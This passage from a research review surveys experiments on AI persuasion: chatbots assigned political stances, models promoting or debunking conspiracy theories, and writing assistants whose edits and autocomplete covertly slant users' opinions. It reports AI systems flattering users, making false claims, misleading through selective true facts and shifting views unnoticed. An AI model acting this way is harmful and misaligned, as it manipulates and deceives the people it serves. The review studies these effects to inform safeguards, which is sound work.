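First ratings in this trial averaged about 6. With m at 6, drift alone would produce the whole immediate shift towards strictness if r were 0.56, and the whole immediate shift towards leniency if r were 0.66. Correlations that low are hard to believe over five minutes, when people can remember their first answer. For the ratings two weeks later, r would have to be 0.47 for strictness and 0.55 for leniency, which is much more plausible for answers to a single question.

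Teng and colleagues checked for drift by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it, and comparing each set with the persuaded ratings that began on the same side. Right after the conversation, only the persuaded ratings had shifted significantly, and the difference from the small-talk ratings was significant in both directions (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect.

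The check on the lasting effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings in the persuaded set stayed about the same, while those in the small-talk set fell (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. They conclude that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets narrowed, so some of the lower rating at two weeks would have happened anyway. The published check does not include the change from the first rating to the third in these split sets, which would show how much of the effect survived.

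Their overall persuasion index does not solve the problem either. It counts every movement towards the middle as a success for the persuasive chatbot, while upward and downward movements offset each other for the small talk. Drift towards the middle alone would therefore make the persuasive chatbot look effective.

Another possible explanation, besides drift, is that discussing an act for five minutes leads people to see two sides of it and moderate their verdict, whichever way the chatbot argues. The small-talk rounds can't rule this out, because nobody discussed the act in them. Both problems would disappear if a coin toss decided which way the chatbot argued in every scenario, as the prompt specified only for ratings of exactly 5. Some people who began at 7 would then hear arguments for a stricter judgement, and neither drift nor moderation could explain a rise to 8.

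### A model told to hold a stance on feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, assigned sides at random. They asked 616 adults in the United Kingdom to rate whether feminism has not gone far enough (0) or has gone too far (10). Three of the four groups then talked aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been retired. For one group, the researchers told the model that it supported the view that feminism has not gone far enough and should maintain this stance "if tenable". For another they gave it the opposite view, and for the third they gave it none. They did not tell it to persuade anyone. The fourth group, the control, recorded a short statement of their own views.

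| Position assigned to the model | Average change in opinion | Estimated effect compared with control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | −1.13 | −0.96 (−1.29 to −0.64) |
| None | −0.54 | −0.37 (−0.66 to −0.09) |
| Too far | +0.18 | +0.38 (0.14 to 0.62) |
| Control, no AI | −0.22 | |

The estimated effects are for someone who starts at the midpoint of the scale. Reversing the model's position changed where such people ended up by 1.34 points, about half the typical spread of opinion in the sample. This is good evidence that the side assigned to the model, in only two sentences of a prompt, affects where people end up on the scale.

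However, people's starting opinions explained about 74% of the variation in their final opinions, and the experimental conditions, including the AI's assigned side, added less than 3%. Most people who began as strong supporters or critics of feminism remained so. The conditions matter more to an organiser who reports an average or counts a majority, because a small shift in the same direction across many people can change either.

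The shift towards "not far enough" was two and a half times as large as the shift towards "too far". Frantzi and colleagues think GPT-4o's training inclines it towards the feminist side, so it argues that side better. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the transcripts, and the results fit this explanation. When GPT-4o had to argue that feminism has gone too far, it changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55% of conversations, compared with about 21% when it argued the opposite. It addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed with it when arguing the "too far" side, compared with 82.7% when arguing the "not far enough" side.

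Yet the asymmetry mostly disappears when the effects are measured against the group whose model had no assigned position. Compared with that group, the "not far enough" instruction moved people by 0.59 points and the "too far" instruction moved them by 0.75 points the other way. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects were equal, but they fit an account in which the model by default moves people about 0.4 points towards "not far enough", and the two instructions add shifts of similar size in opposite directions. On this account, the model's evasiveness did not make it a noticeably weaker advocate. An organiser who gave each version to half the participants to balance them out would still get an average shift of about 0.3 points towards "not far enough".

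The default lean could come from the model's training. The researchers acknowledge that it could also arise because arguments that feminism has gone too far are less familiar or less widely accepted. Testing one model on one topic cannot show which explanation is right. The model with no assigned position also differed from the non-directive AI in the reflection trials, because its prompt did not tell it to stay neutral or avoid recommending a view. Its result is closer to what happens when an organiser gives a model a topic and no further instructions.

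The result differs from Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that politically leaning models had no meaningful effect unless they were instructed to argue. Frantzi and colleagues' instruction to support and maintain a position falls somewhere between having a political leaning and being told to argue. Their conversations were also spoken, which may have affected the result, but no comparison with text conversations tests this.

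Participants rated the conversations about equally persuasive whichever position the model held, although the actual shifts in opinion differed. The model flattered users or softened its disagreement in at least 87% of conversations in every condition. When it did, participants rated the conversation 1.7 points more persuasive on a scale from 0 to 10, but their opinions did not change detectably more. Very few conversations lacked this behavior, so the comparison could have missed a difference of up to half a point.

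About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check do not appear in the final analysis. Losses did not differ significantly between conditions, but the result was close (p = 0.064), and the "too far" group was the smallest, with 137 people against 164 in the control group. If people who disliked that model's position were more likely to leave, those who stayed may have been easier to persuade. The remaining participants had similar starting opinions across groups, which makes a serious distortion less likely. The researchers did not measure whether the shifts lasted.

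### Political persuasion on a large scale

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments to find out which design choices make an AI persuasive. Their three studies tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the AI tried to persuade them.

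The AI argued for one preset position on each issue, with left-leaning and right-leaning positions balanced across the set. The experiments measure p in the formula above but not q, because the AI never argued the other side of the same issue. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion 9.4 points compared with the control group. If arguments for the opposite side were equally effective, groups hearing opposite sides would finish nearly 19 points apart.

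| Design choice | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Selecting each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

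The largest difference was between two versions of the same commercial model that are thought to be equal in size and to differ only in their later training. An organiser could therefore keep the same prompt and assigned side but get a much stronger shift after the developer updates the model. This comparison covers only one pair of versions, so it indicates how much later training can matter but not how much it usually does.

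The method of selecting replies resembles the Habermas Machine's. At each turn a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a reward model chose one. This reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change, whereas the Habermas Machine's predicts which text people will prefer. Selecting replies this way raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, which had already undergone extensive post-training, the average gain was only about 0.6 points.

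Personal data made little difference. Giving the model people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some conditions their age, education, party and other details, never added more than one point of persuasion. Providing more information worked better. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, but the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so something else about the prompts may explain part of that link.

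One prompt told the model to appeal to the person's core moral values, and another told it to draw out the person's own views before arguing. Both were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. This suggests that much of the persuasion came from changing people's beliefs about facts rather than their value priorities.

Many of those claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings correlated well with those of human professionals, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the prompt called for facts and evidence, compared with 78% for other prompts. The false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded, though. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because a model asked for a great many facts runs out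 of true ones.

One month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. After Rahman and colleagues' non-directive conversations, value priorities stayed shifted for only a few minutes. But the GPT-4o effect still declined substantially over the month, so Teng and colleagues' report of an effect that grows over two weeks looks unusual, and drift is more likely to have contributed to it.

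Elections let researchers fully reverse the assigned side, because an AI can argue for either candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the top two candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted candidate preferences by more than traditional video adverts usually do. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, close to Hackenburg and colleagues' figure.

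According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but it evidently still had an effect. In a commentary published with the trial, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful. If an organiser treats two groups of voters identically except for the candidate the AI argues for, one group may therefore receive less accurate information than the other.

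*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a more recent trial, compares AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Its results suggest that an organiser who wanted to steer people would gain little by hiring skilled humans instead of using AI.

 The AI was the more persuasive in this 2026 trial.

### Conspiracy beliefs in both directions

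Conspiracy theories can be used to test whether the truth limits what an AI can make people believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with counterevidence, lastingly reduced belief. They were challenging a common view among psychologists that evidence hardly affects believers because they want to believe. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers warned that the same technique could also convince people of conspiracy theories.

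*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. Because participants were unsure, their belief could rise or fall, and the studies avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other respects.

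The first study used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these changes was not significant. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation. The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, and the results were nearly the same, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

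People who started with similar doubts finished about 25 points apart, depending on which side the AI argued. Participants in the first study rated the two versions as about equally unbiased. Across the four studies, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, so an organiser who reassures participants that the AI is trustworthy may also make them easier to steer.

Large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In the first study, 16% of participants who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for one. Costello and colleagues suggest that arguing for the truth may be more likely to produce large changes of mind. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because belief started at around 55, which left 55 points to fall but only 45 to rise.

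After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and another AI corrected its false claims. In the first study, belief then fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. This is encouraging, but people outside an experiment cannot count on an immediate correction or an admission of deceit. Participants who had heard only arguments against their theory finished 12.1 points below their starting level. Hearing the case for the theory first may therefore have had a lasting effect, although the correction was not the same as a full conversation against the theory.

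### How far truth limits steering

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against conspiracies worked as well as before, but promoting them became much harder. In 14.8% of the conversations meant to promote a theory, the model did not promote it. It often argued against the theory as it presented the facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did promote the theory, the effect was 64% as large as without the instruction. Together, these figures imply an average rise in belief of roughly 4 points, about a third of the rise without the instruction.

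The remaining effect came largely from true statements. An AI can mention a suspicious fact and leave out the ordinary explanation, or place two true claims side by side to suggest a false conclusion. Even without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of the second study's promotional conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average promotional conversation. Checking each claim would therefore not stop an AI mediator from leading people to a false belief.

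The fourth study used newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change when promoting the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The four models received the same instructions, but whether participants' belief rose or fell depended on which model they got. Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini but raised belief at least as much, which agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that fabrication adds little to persuasion. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

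Truth mattered more for what people would say in public than for what they believed privately. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was significant. Private belief moved by similar amounts in both directions. After the same conversation, an organiser who asks people to state a view publicly may therefore find less steering than one who asks them to rate it privately.

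Together, the two lines of research on conspiracies suggest that accuracy limits steering only when a developer or organiser requires it, and then only partly. The limit is probably weaker for values. A truthful model has few accurate points with which to argue that the moon landing was faked. But it can defend or criticise a manager who promotes a relative without saying anything false, because the pressure from the family and the unfairness to other employees can both be real and the model can mention only one of them.

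## Studies of AI that edits or co-writes what people say

People can see when an AI is arguing with them, but an AI editor or writing assistant supplies words that they send as their own. Readers can mistake a slant in those words for the sender's opinion, and the slant may also change what the sender thinks.

### How edits shift the opinion in a text

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) on 13 contested topics. They collected human-written social media posts and one-sentence arguments, then asked the models to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts. The requests were ordinary, such as to make a post more engaging, and the system prompt told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

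The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used an embedding model, a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, on texts that already had a label for or against. Averaging each set gave them a typical text in favour and a typical text against. The score of any other text depends on which of these it resembles more:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₀)/T))

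Here s₁ is the text's similarity to the typical text in favour, s₀ is its similarity to the typical text against, and T is a constant that controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. A text equally similar to both scores 0.5. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from five embedding models, which together put 87% of the human-written posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side. An edit's slant is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

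Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, shifted posts significantly on all six topics, towards "in favour" on five and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed a broadly similar pattern, though the slant was not significant for a few combinations of model and topic. One post, which had a feminist hashtag, said that wanting to make the world better for everyone apparently made the writer ugly. Llama's version called the writer "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

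These results exclude posts whose edited version took the opposite side of the question, because a user would probably not share them. These reversals were common on some topics. The table shows the share of texts starting on one side that ended up on the other, for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the audit.

| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
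|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some reversals happened because a model missed sarcasm. One post mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer, and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model rewrote the post as a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice.

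The slant may come from tone rather than politics. Gemma's edits made posts more favourable to both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, who were opponents in 2016, when the posts first appeared. Asking a model to polish a post probably makes it warmer, and posts that support a person or cause tend to be warmer than posts that attack one. This would also explain the result for atheism. The printed examples of posts against atheism are religious and mostly reverent, while those in favour mock religious belief, so making a post more uplifting would move it closer to the religious side.

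To check their method, the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, and the slant changed accordingly. Its slant in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instruction became more conservative. So the scores respond to political content, but this check does not show how much of the slant without such instructions comes from tone.

The researchers tested whether models edit towards the views they express by having each one complete a sentence such as "Regarding abortion, I believe that". Models whose completions were more favourable to a topic tended to push posts about it further in favour, with a correlation of 0.41. Expressed views therefore account for only about 17% of the variation in slant (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models' completions were positive, but their edits tended to push posts against it. An organiser who vets an AI editor by asking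 for its opinions could easily miss the slant of its edits.

Models from different families expressed similar opinions and introduced similar slants, which Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest may come from training on much of the same internet text. The size of the effect varied more, with the share of anti-feminist posts that ended up in favour of feminism ranging from 17% with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to 61% with Gemma 3 12B. Switching to another developer's model might therefore weaken a slant but would be unlikely to reverse it. The Habermas Machine's bias test could not detect a slant that affects every group equally.

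### What human readers see in edited opinions

Programs scored the opinions in that audit, but Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from each participant's rating, bullet points or full text, which the participant could edit until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

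Readers who did not know that AI was involved rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. They also saw these writers as more optimistic and less angry, which fits the idea that AI editing makes a text warmer. All three models changed readers' impressions in the same direction.

If AI exaggerates everyone's opinion equally, supporters and opponents of a policy seem further apart, but their average position need not change. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found something closer to the opposite of exaggeration, since extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. The tasks may explain the difference. Röttger and colleagues gave the model an opinion to express, whereas someone who lets a model write more of an essay may get a survey of both sides.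 The same essay study found that models changed the meaning of texts even when told to correct only the grammar.

Participants in Röttger and colleagues' study disliked the idea of AI making them look more extreme, but warning another group about this did not lead them to edit more. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which was not a significant change. When the researchers instead generated several drafts and selected the one that reward models predicted would be closest to the writer's stance, the exaggeration fell to 3.4 points, but people preferred the AI's paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected drafts also made writers seem less clear and confident, so the qualities people liked were hard to separate from the ones that exaggerated their views.

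### Whether slanted suggestions change the writer's mind

People may send a slanted text without coming to believe it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), which had 1,506 Americans write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word, ask for new ones or ignore them. For half of these people, a hidden prompt made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

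People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Some of the effect came from convenience, since it was larger among people who finished quickly. But it was still significant among those who spent four to six minutes on their post, and people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

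In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The negative assistant shifted answers the other way (d = 0.19). The researchers' choice of which side the assistant took therefore made a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two assisted groups, even though the assistant only offered to finish people's sentences.

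Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose view the assistant supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions balanced.

The researchers did not ask for people's opinions before the writing task, in case stating a view committed them to it. The comparison between groups is still sound, but it cannot show whose opinions changed. People writing alone usually began with points in favour of social media and ended critically. The positive assistant may therefore have kept some people from becoming more critical as they wrote, rather than making them more favourable than they were at the start.

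Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, filled this gap in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help, some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. People who received the suggestions ended almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help.

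That is about 12% of the scale's length. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average persuasive conversation moved people by 9.4% of the length of the scale used there. The topics and scales differ too much for a close comparison, but suggesting words may influence people about as much as openly arguing with them does.

The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the information in them does not fully explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions moved towards the AI's side. These users were not a random sample, but that probably makes the finding stronger. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none should have started further from its side than average. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to influence them, much as a facilitator's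 restated proposal may anchor a group.

In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of people who used it moved towards its side, while those of the control group did not move. This is better evidence that people changed their minds. However, the AI seems to have taken only one side of each topic, so the experiment does not show how far apart people's opinions would have been after using assistants with opposite leanings.

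Around three-quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift, so failing to notice the slant cannot be the main reason people's views shifted.

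In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, by contrast, a debriefing reversed the AI's effect. That debriefing included a second AI that corrected specific false claims, whereas someone who learns only that suggestions leaned one way has no specific claim to correct. People may also find it harder to discount an argument they have just written themselves. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might have adjusted their opinion to match what they had written, inferred their opinion from it, or had one side's arguments freshest in mind. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations and measured only short-term effects.

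Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Röttger and colleagues' results lend this habit some support, because AI changed readers' impressions about half as much when it started from a full paragraph as when it started from a rating or bullet points. But the habit would not prevent the stance changes found in the text audit, where the models also started from finished posts.

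### When the AI edits only for tone

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, found that an AI can rewrite political messages without detectably moving anyone's position. In October 2022 they paired 1,574 Americans for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three alternatives to every other message they wrote, before it was sent. One restated the partner's point to show understanding, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

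People accepted a rephrasing from the AI two-thirds of the time. Once it had offered at least one, their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher. The partners also became more willing to respect political opponents in general, by about 2.5 points, or about 6 if the conversation lasted long enough for four rephrasings. The people with the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, but they too became more willing to respect opponents. Views on gun policy changed no more than in chats without the AI. The researchers found no lasting effects when they contacted people again almost three months later.

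Several differences could explain why this assistant did not shift policy positions although the slanted ones did. It had no side to promote, and it helped people on both sides, so even if its wording strengthened each user's case, the effects could have cancelled out on average. Rephrasing also kept messages on the same topics, although a message can stay on background checks and still become less critical of them. And many Americans have firm opinions on gun control, whereas Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a less entrenched topic. The null result is good news for this design, but it does not show that asking an AI to be polite prevents steering, given that Tsirtsis and colleagues' models also had instructions to preserve meaning.

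An AI writing assistant can affect whose views people hear without changing their positions. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) studied 711 people who discussed a political topic in small chat groups and could switch groups after each of four three-minute rounds. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that reinforced the user's own stance. In others, the researchers also included the other members' stances in its prompt and told it to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

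With the prompt for common ground, people ended up in more politically mixed groups. The correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group fell by 0.135 over the session, a significantly faster decline than in sessions without AI. The prompt that reinforced each person's stance did not change this correlation significantly, but it increased the distance between groups' average opinions. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their stance. Small changes may have gone unrecorded because participants did not have to restate their stance each round, but most of the effect must have come from people moving between groups. Showing participants the same advice about common ground, without suggested messages, had no detectable effect on how they sorted themselves.

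### How a small slant could grow across a network

A slant that hardly matters for one post could matter more if millions of people write through the same AI and read each other's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues study this with a standard model of opinion change by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen. In each round, every person averages the view they started with and the AI-edited views of the people they follow:

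next view of i = λ × (initial view of i) + (1 − λ) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(current view of j)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give their initial view. The weights wᵢⱼ say how much person i listens to each person j, and add up to 1 for each listener. The function f is the AI's edit. In the simplest version,

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the view that the AI leaves unchanged, and m is between 0 and 1. The closer m is to 1, the lighter the edit. The researchers compare the AI to an invisible neighbour whom everyone listens to and whose opinion never changes.

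Suppose λ is 0.3, m is 0.9, ν is 0.8 and people's initial views average 0.5. Suppose also that each person has the same total influence on others, as they would if every pair of friends influenced each other equally. Without AI, discussion would leave the average at 0.5. With AI, a single edit raises the average expressed view to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.

After one round, the average view people actually hold is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. When they post again, the AI edits these slightly higher views, so the average rises to about 0.534 in the next round and 0.543 in the one after. The rises shrink until the average reaches a value a that another round would not change:

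a = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9a + 0.1 × 0.8)

Solving this gives a ≈ 0.557, so the long-run rise is about 0.057, nearly twice the effect of one edit. In general,

long-run rise = (effect of one edit) × (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

If people give their initial view a weight of 0.1, the average rises by about 0.14. If they give it no weight, the average ends up at the AI's 0.8, however light each edit is. With a weight of 0.5, the average rises by only about 0.027, slightly less than the effect of a single edit. The feedback therefore amplifies a slant only when people are fairly willing to move away from their initial opinions.

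The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts. They replaced the simple formula with Gemma's measured edits and assumed that 60% of users always applied them. For abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

### Which parts of the model human data support

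The model assumes that people post what the AI gives them. Röttger and colleagues found that participants rarely edited the AI's text, which supports this assumption for people asked to use AI. People used AI less when they could choose whether to use it. In Huq and colleagues' experiment, participants made no changes to 96% of the suggestions they adopted, but they wrote more than half of all messages themselves.

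It also assumes that readers respond to the edited view as if it were the author's own. Röttger and colleagues tested this with another 7,996 readers. On a 100-point scale, readers moved 1.4 points further towards a paragraph's position when AI had written it than when a person had. This advantage appeared only where the AI's version had greatly changed impressions of the writer. AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the weakness of those paragraphs may explain part of the advantage.

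The evidence is less favourable to the formula for f. The formula pulls every opinion towards ν, so an edit would make someone at 0.95 sound more moderate, but Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people sound more extreme. The simulations avoid this problem by using edits measured from real texts, though those measurements come from the embedding scores rather than from readers.

In the model, each person also keeps listening to the same people. Huq and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is wrong, because AI suggestions changed which groups people joined. An AI that helped opponents keep talking might spread a slant to people who would otherwise never have heard it, while one that drove them apart might confine the slant to one side.

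The model could underestimate the effect because it lets an edited post influence its readers but not its author. Jakesch's and Williams-Ceci's experiments found that authors' own views shifted. Those experiments did not test polishing a finished post, but if it has a similar effect on the author, opinion would shift even among people who never read each other's posts.

The size of the long-run effect is the least certain part. Earlier studies have tested Friedkin and Johnsen's original model on real groups, but Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the values of λ in their simulations instead of measuring them in people who read AI-edited posts. In the worked example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the result about five times as large. The model is good evidence that small slants can accumulate, but not that they have done so on any platform. The researchers call for a large study of real users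 to test whether they have.

### How one instruction slanted a feature on X

The function f can also represent an AI that adds context for readers instead of editing for writers. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts its AI model, Grok, to give background on a post. X has published the feature's prompt, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could reproduce the feature and test the effect of each instruction.

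The researchers used 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. Grok explained each post five times, with three bullet points per explanation, giving 1,170 claims. Another AI model classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported that position and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, most of the claims agreed with it and 4% disagreed. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok supported anti-abortion posts 24 percentage points more often than posts for abortion rights (95% interval 9 to 38).

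The prompt contained four guidelines for good explanations, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The one that mattered for the gap instructed Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion regardless of whether others approve.) Including this guideline increased the gap by 20 percentage points (11 to 28), and without it the gap was no longer significant. The guideline asking for only relevant context increased the number of neutral claims, while the one asking for scientific evidence reduced it.

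The sentence does not mention abortion or favour a side. Perhaps Grok treated support for abortion rights as the mainstream narrative to challenge, although the test does not show why the wording had this effect. An organiser hoping to make a mediator more independent could write a similar sentence and give the mediator a slant without realising it. Detecting this effect took a test that removed each sentence of the prompt in turn, which outsiders could run only because X had published the prompt.

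The researchers tested one topic, using posts from 2016, and ran Grok through its developer interface instead of pressing the button on X. They did not measure whether the explanations changed readers' opinions. Such an effect is plausible, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI persuades people more when it supplies facts and evidence. But their participants talked with the AI for several minutes, while someone on X may only glance at three bullet points.

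## Comparisons between AI conversations and deliberation among people

A mediator's slant matters less if people would have reached similar views by talking to each other. In the Habermas Machine trials, groups converged about as much when a human's statement won as when the AI's did, but that comparison measured agreement, not the direction in which opinions moved. Hewitt and colleagues examined direction by comparing opinion shifts after chatbot conversations with shifts in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals.

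### Deliberative polls as a standard

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and give participants a balanced briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, with a moderator who keeps the discussion going but offers no opinions. Between discussions, they question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, everyone answers the survey again in private. Groups don't try to reach a consensus, so nobody has to compromise.

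In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose that an AI should influence a person roughly as a deliberative poll on the same topic would have done. They chose this standard because people who disagree about a policy, such as a wealth tax, may still agree on a fair way to discuss it. Judging models by which way they move people would not work, they argue, because people disagree about which way is right. A benchmark that rewarded models for leaving opinions alone would penalise good influence along with bad, since accurate information about a policy may change someone's mind for the better.

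The researchers think polls influence participants mostly in good ways. Participants learn facts, hear from people who disagree with them, and change their minds for reasons they recognise as their own. The researchers do not want developers to train models to match the polls, and they accept that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. They would worry about a near-zero or negative correlation. They concede that someone has to choose what goes into a briefing and that no choice is completely neutral.

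### Sixty-five proposals and six models

The benchmark, DeliberationBench, draws on four polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Of its 65 proposals, 29 concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 concern chatbots, including whether they should use people's online activity to personalise their answers.

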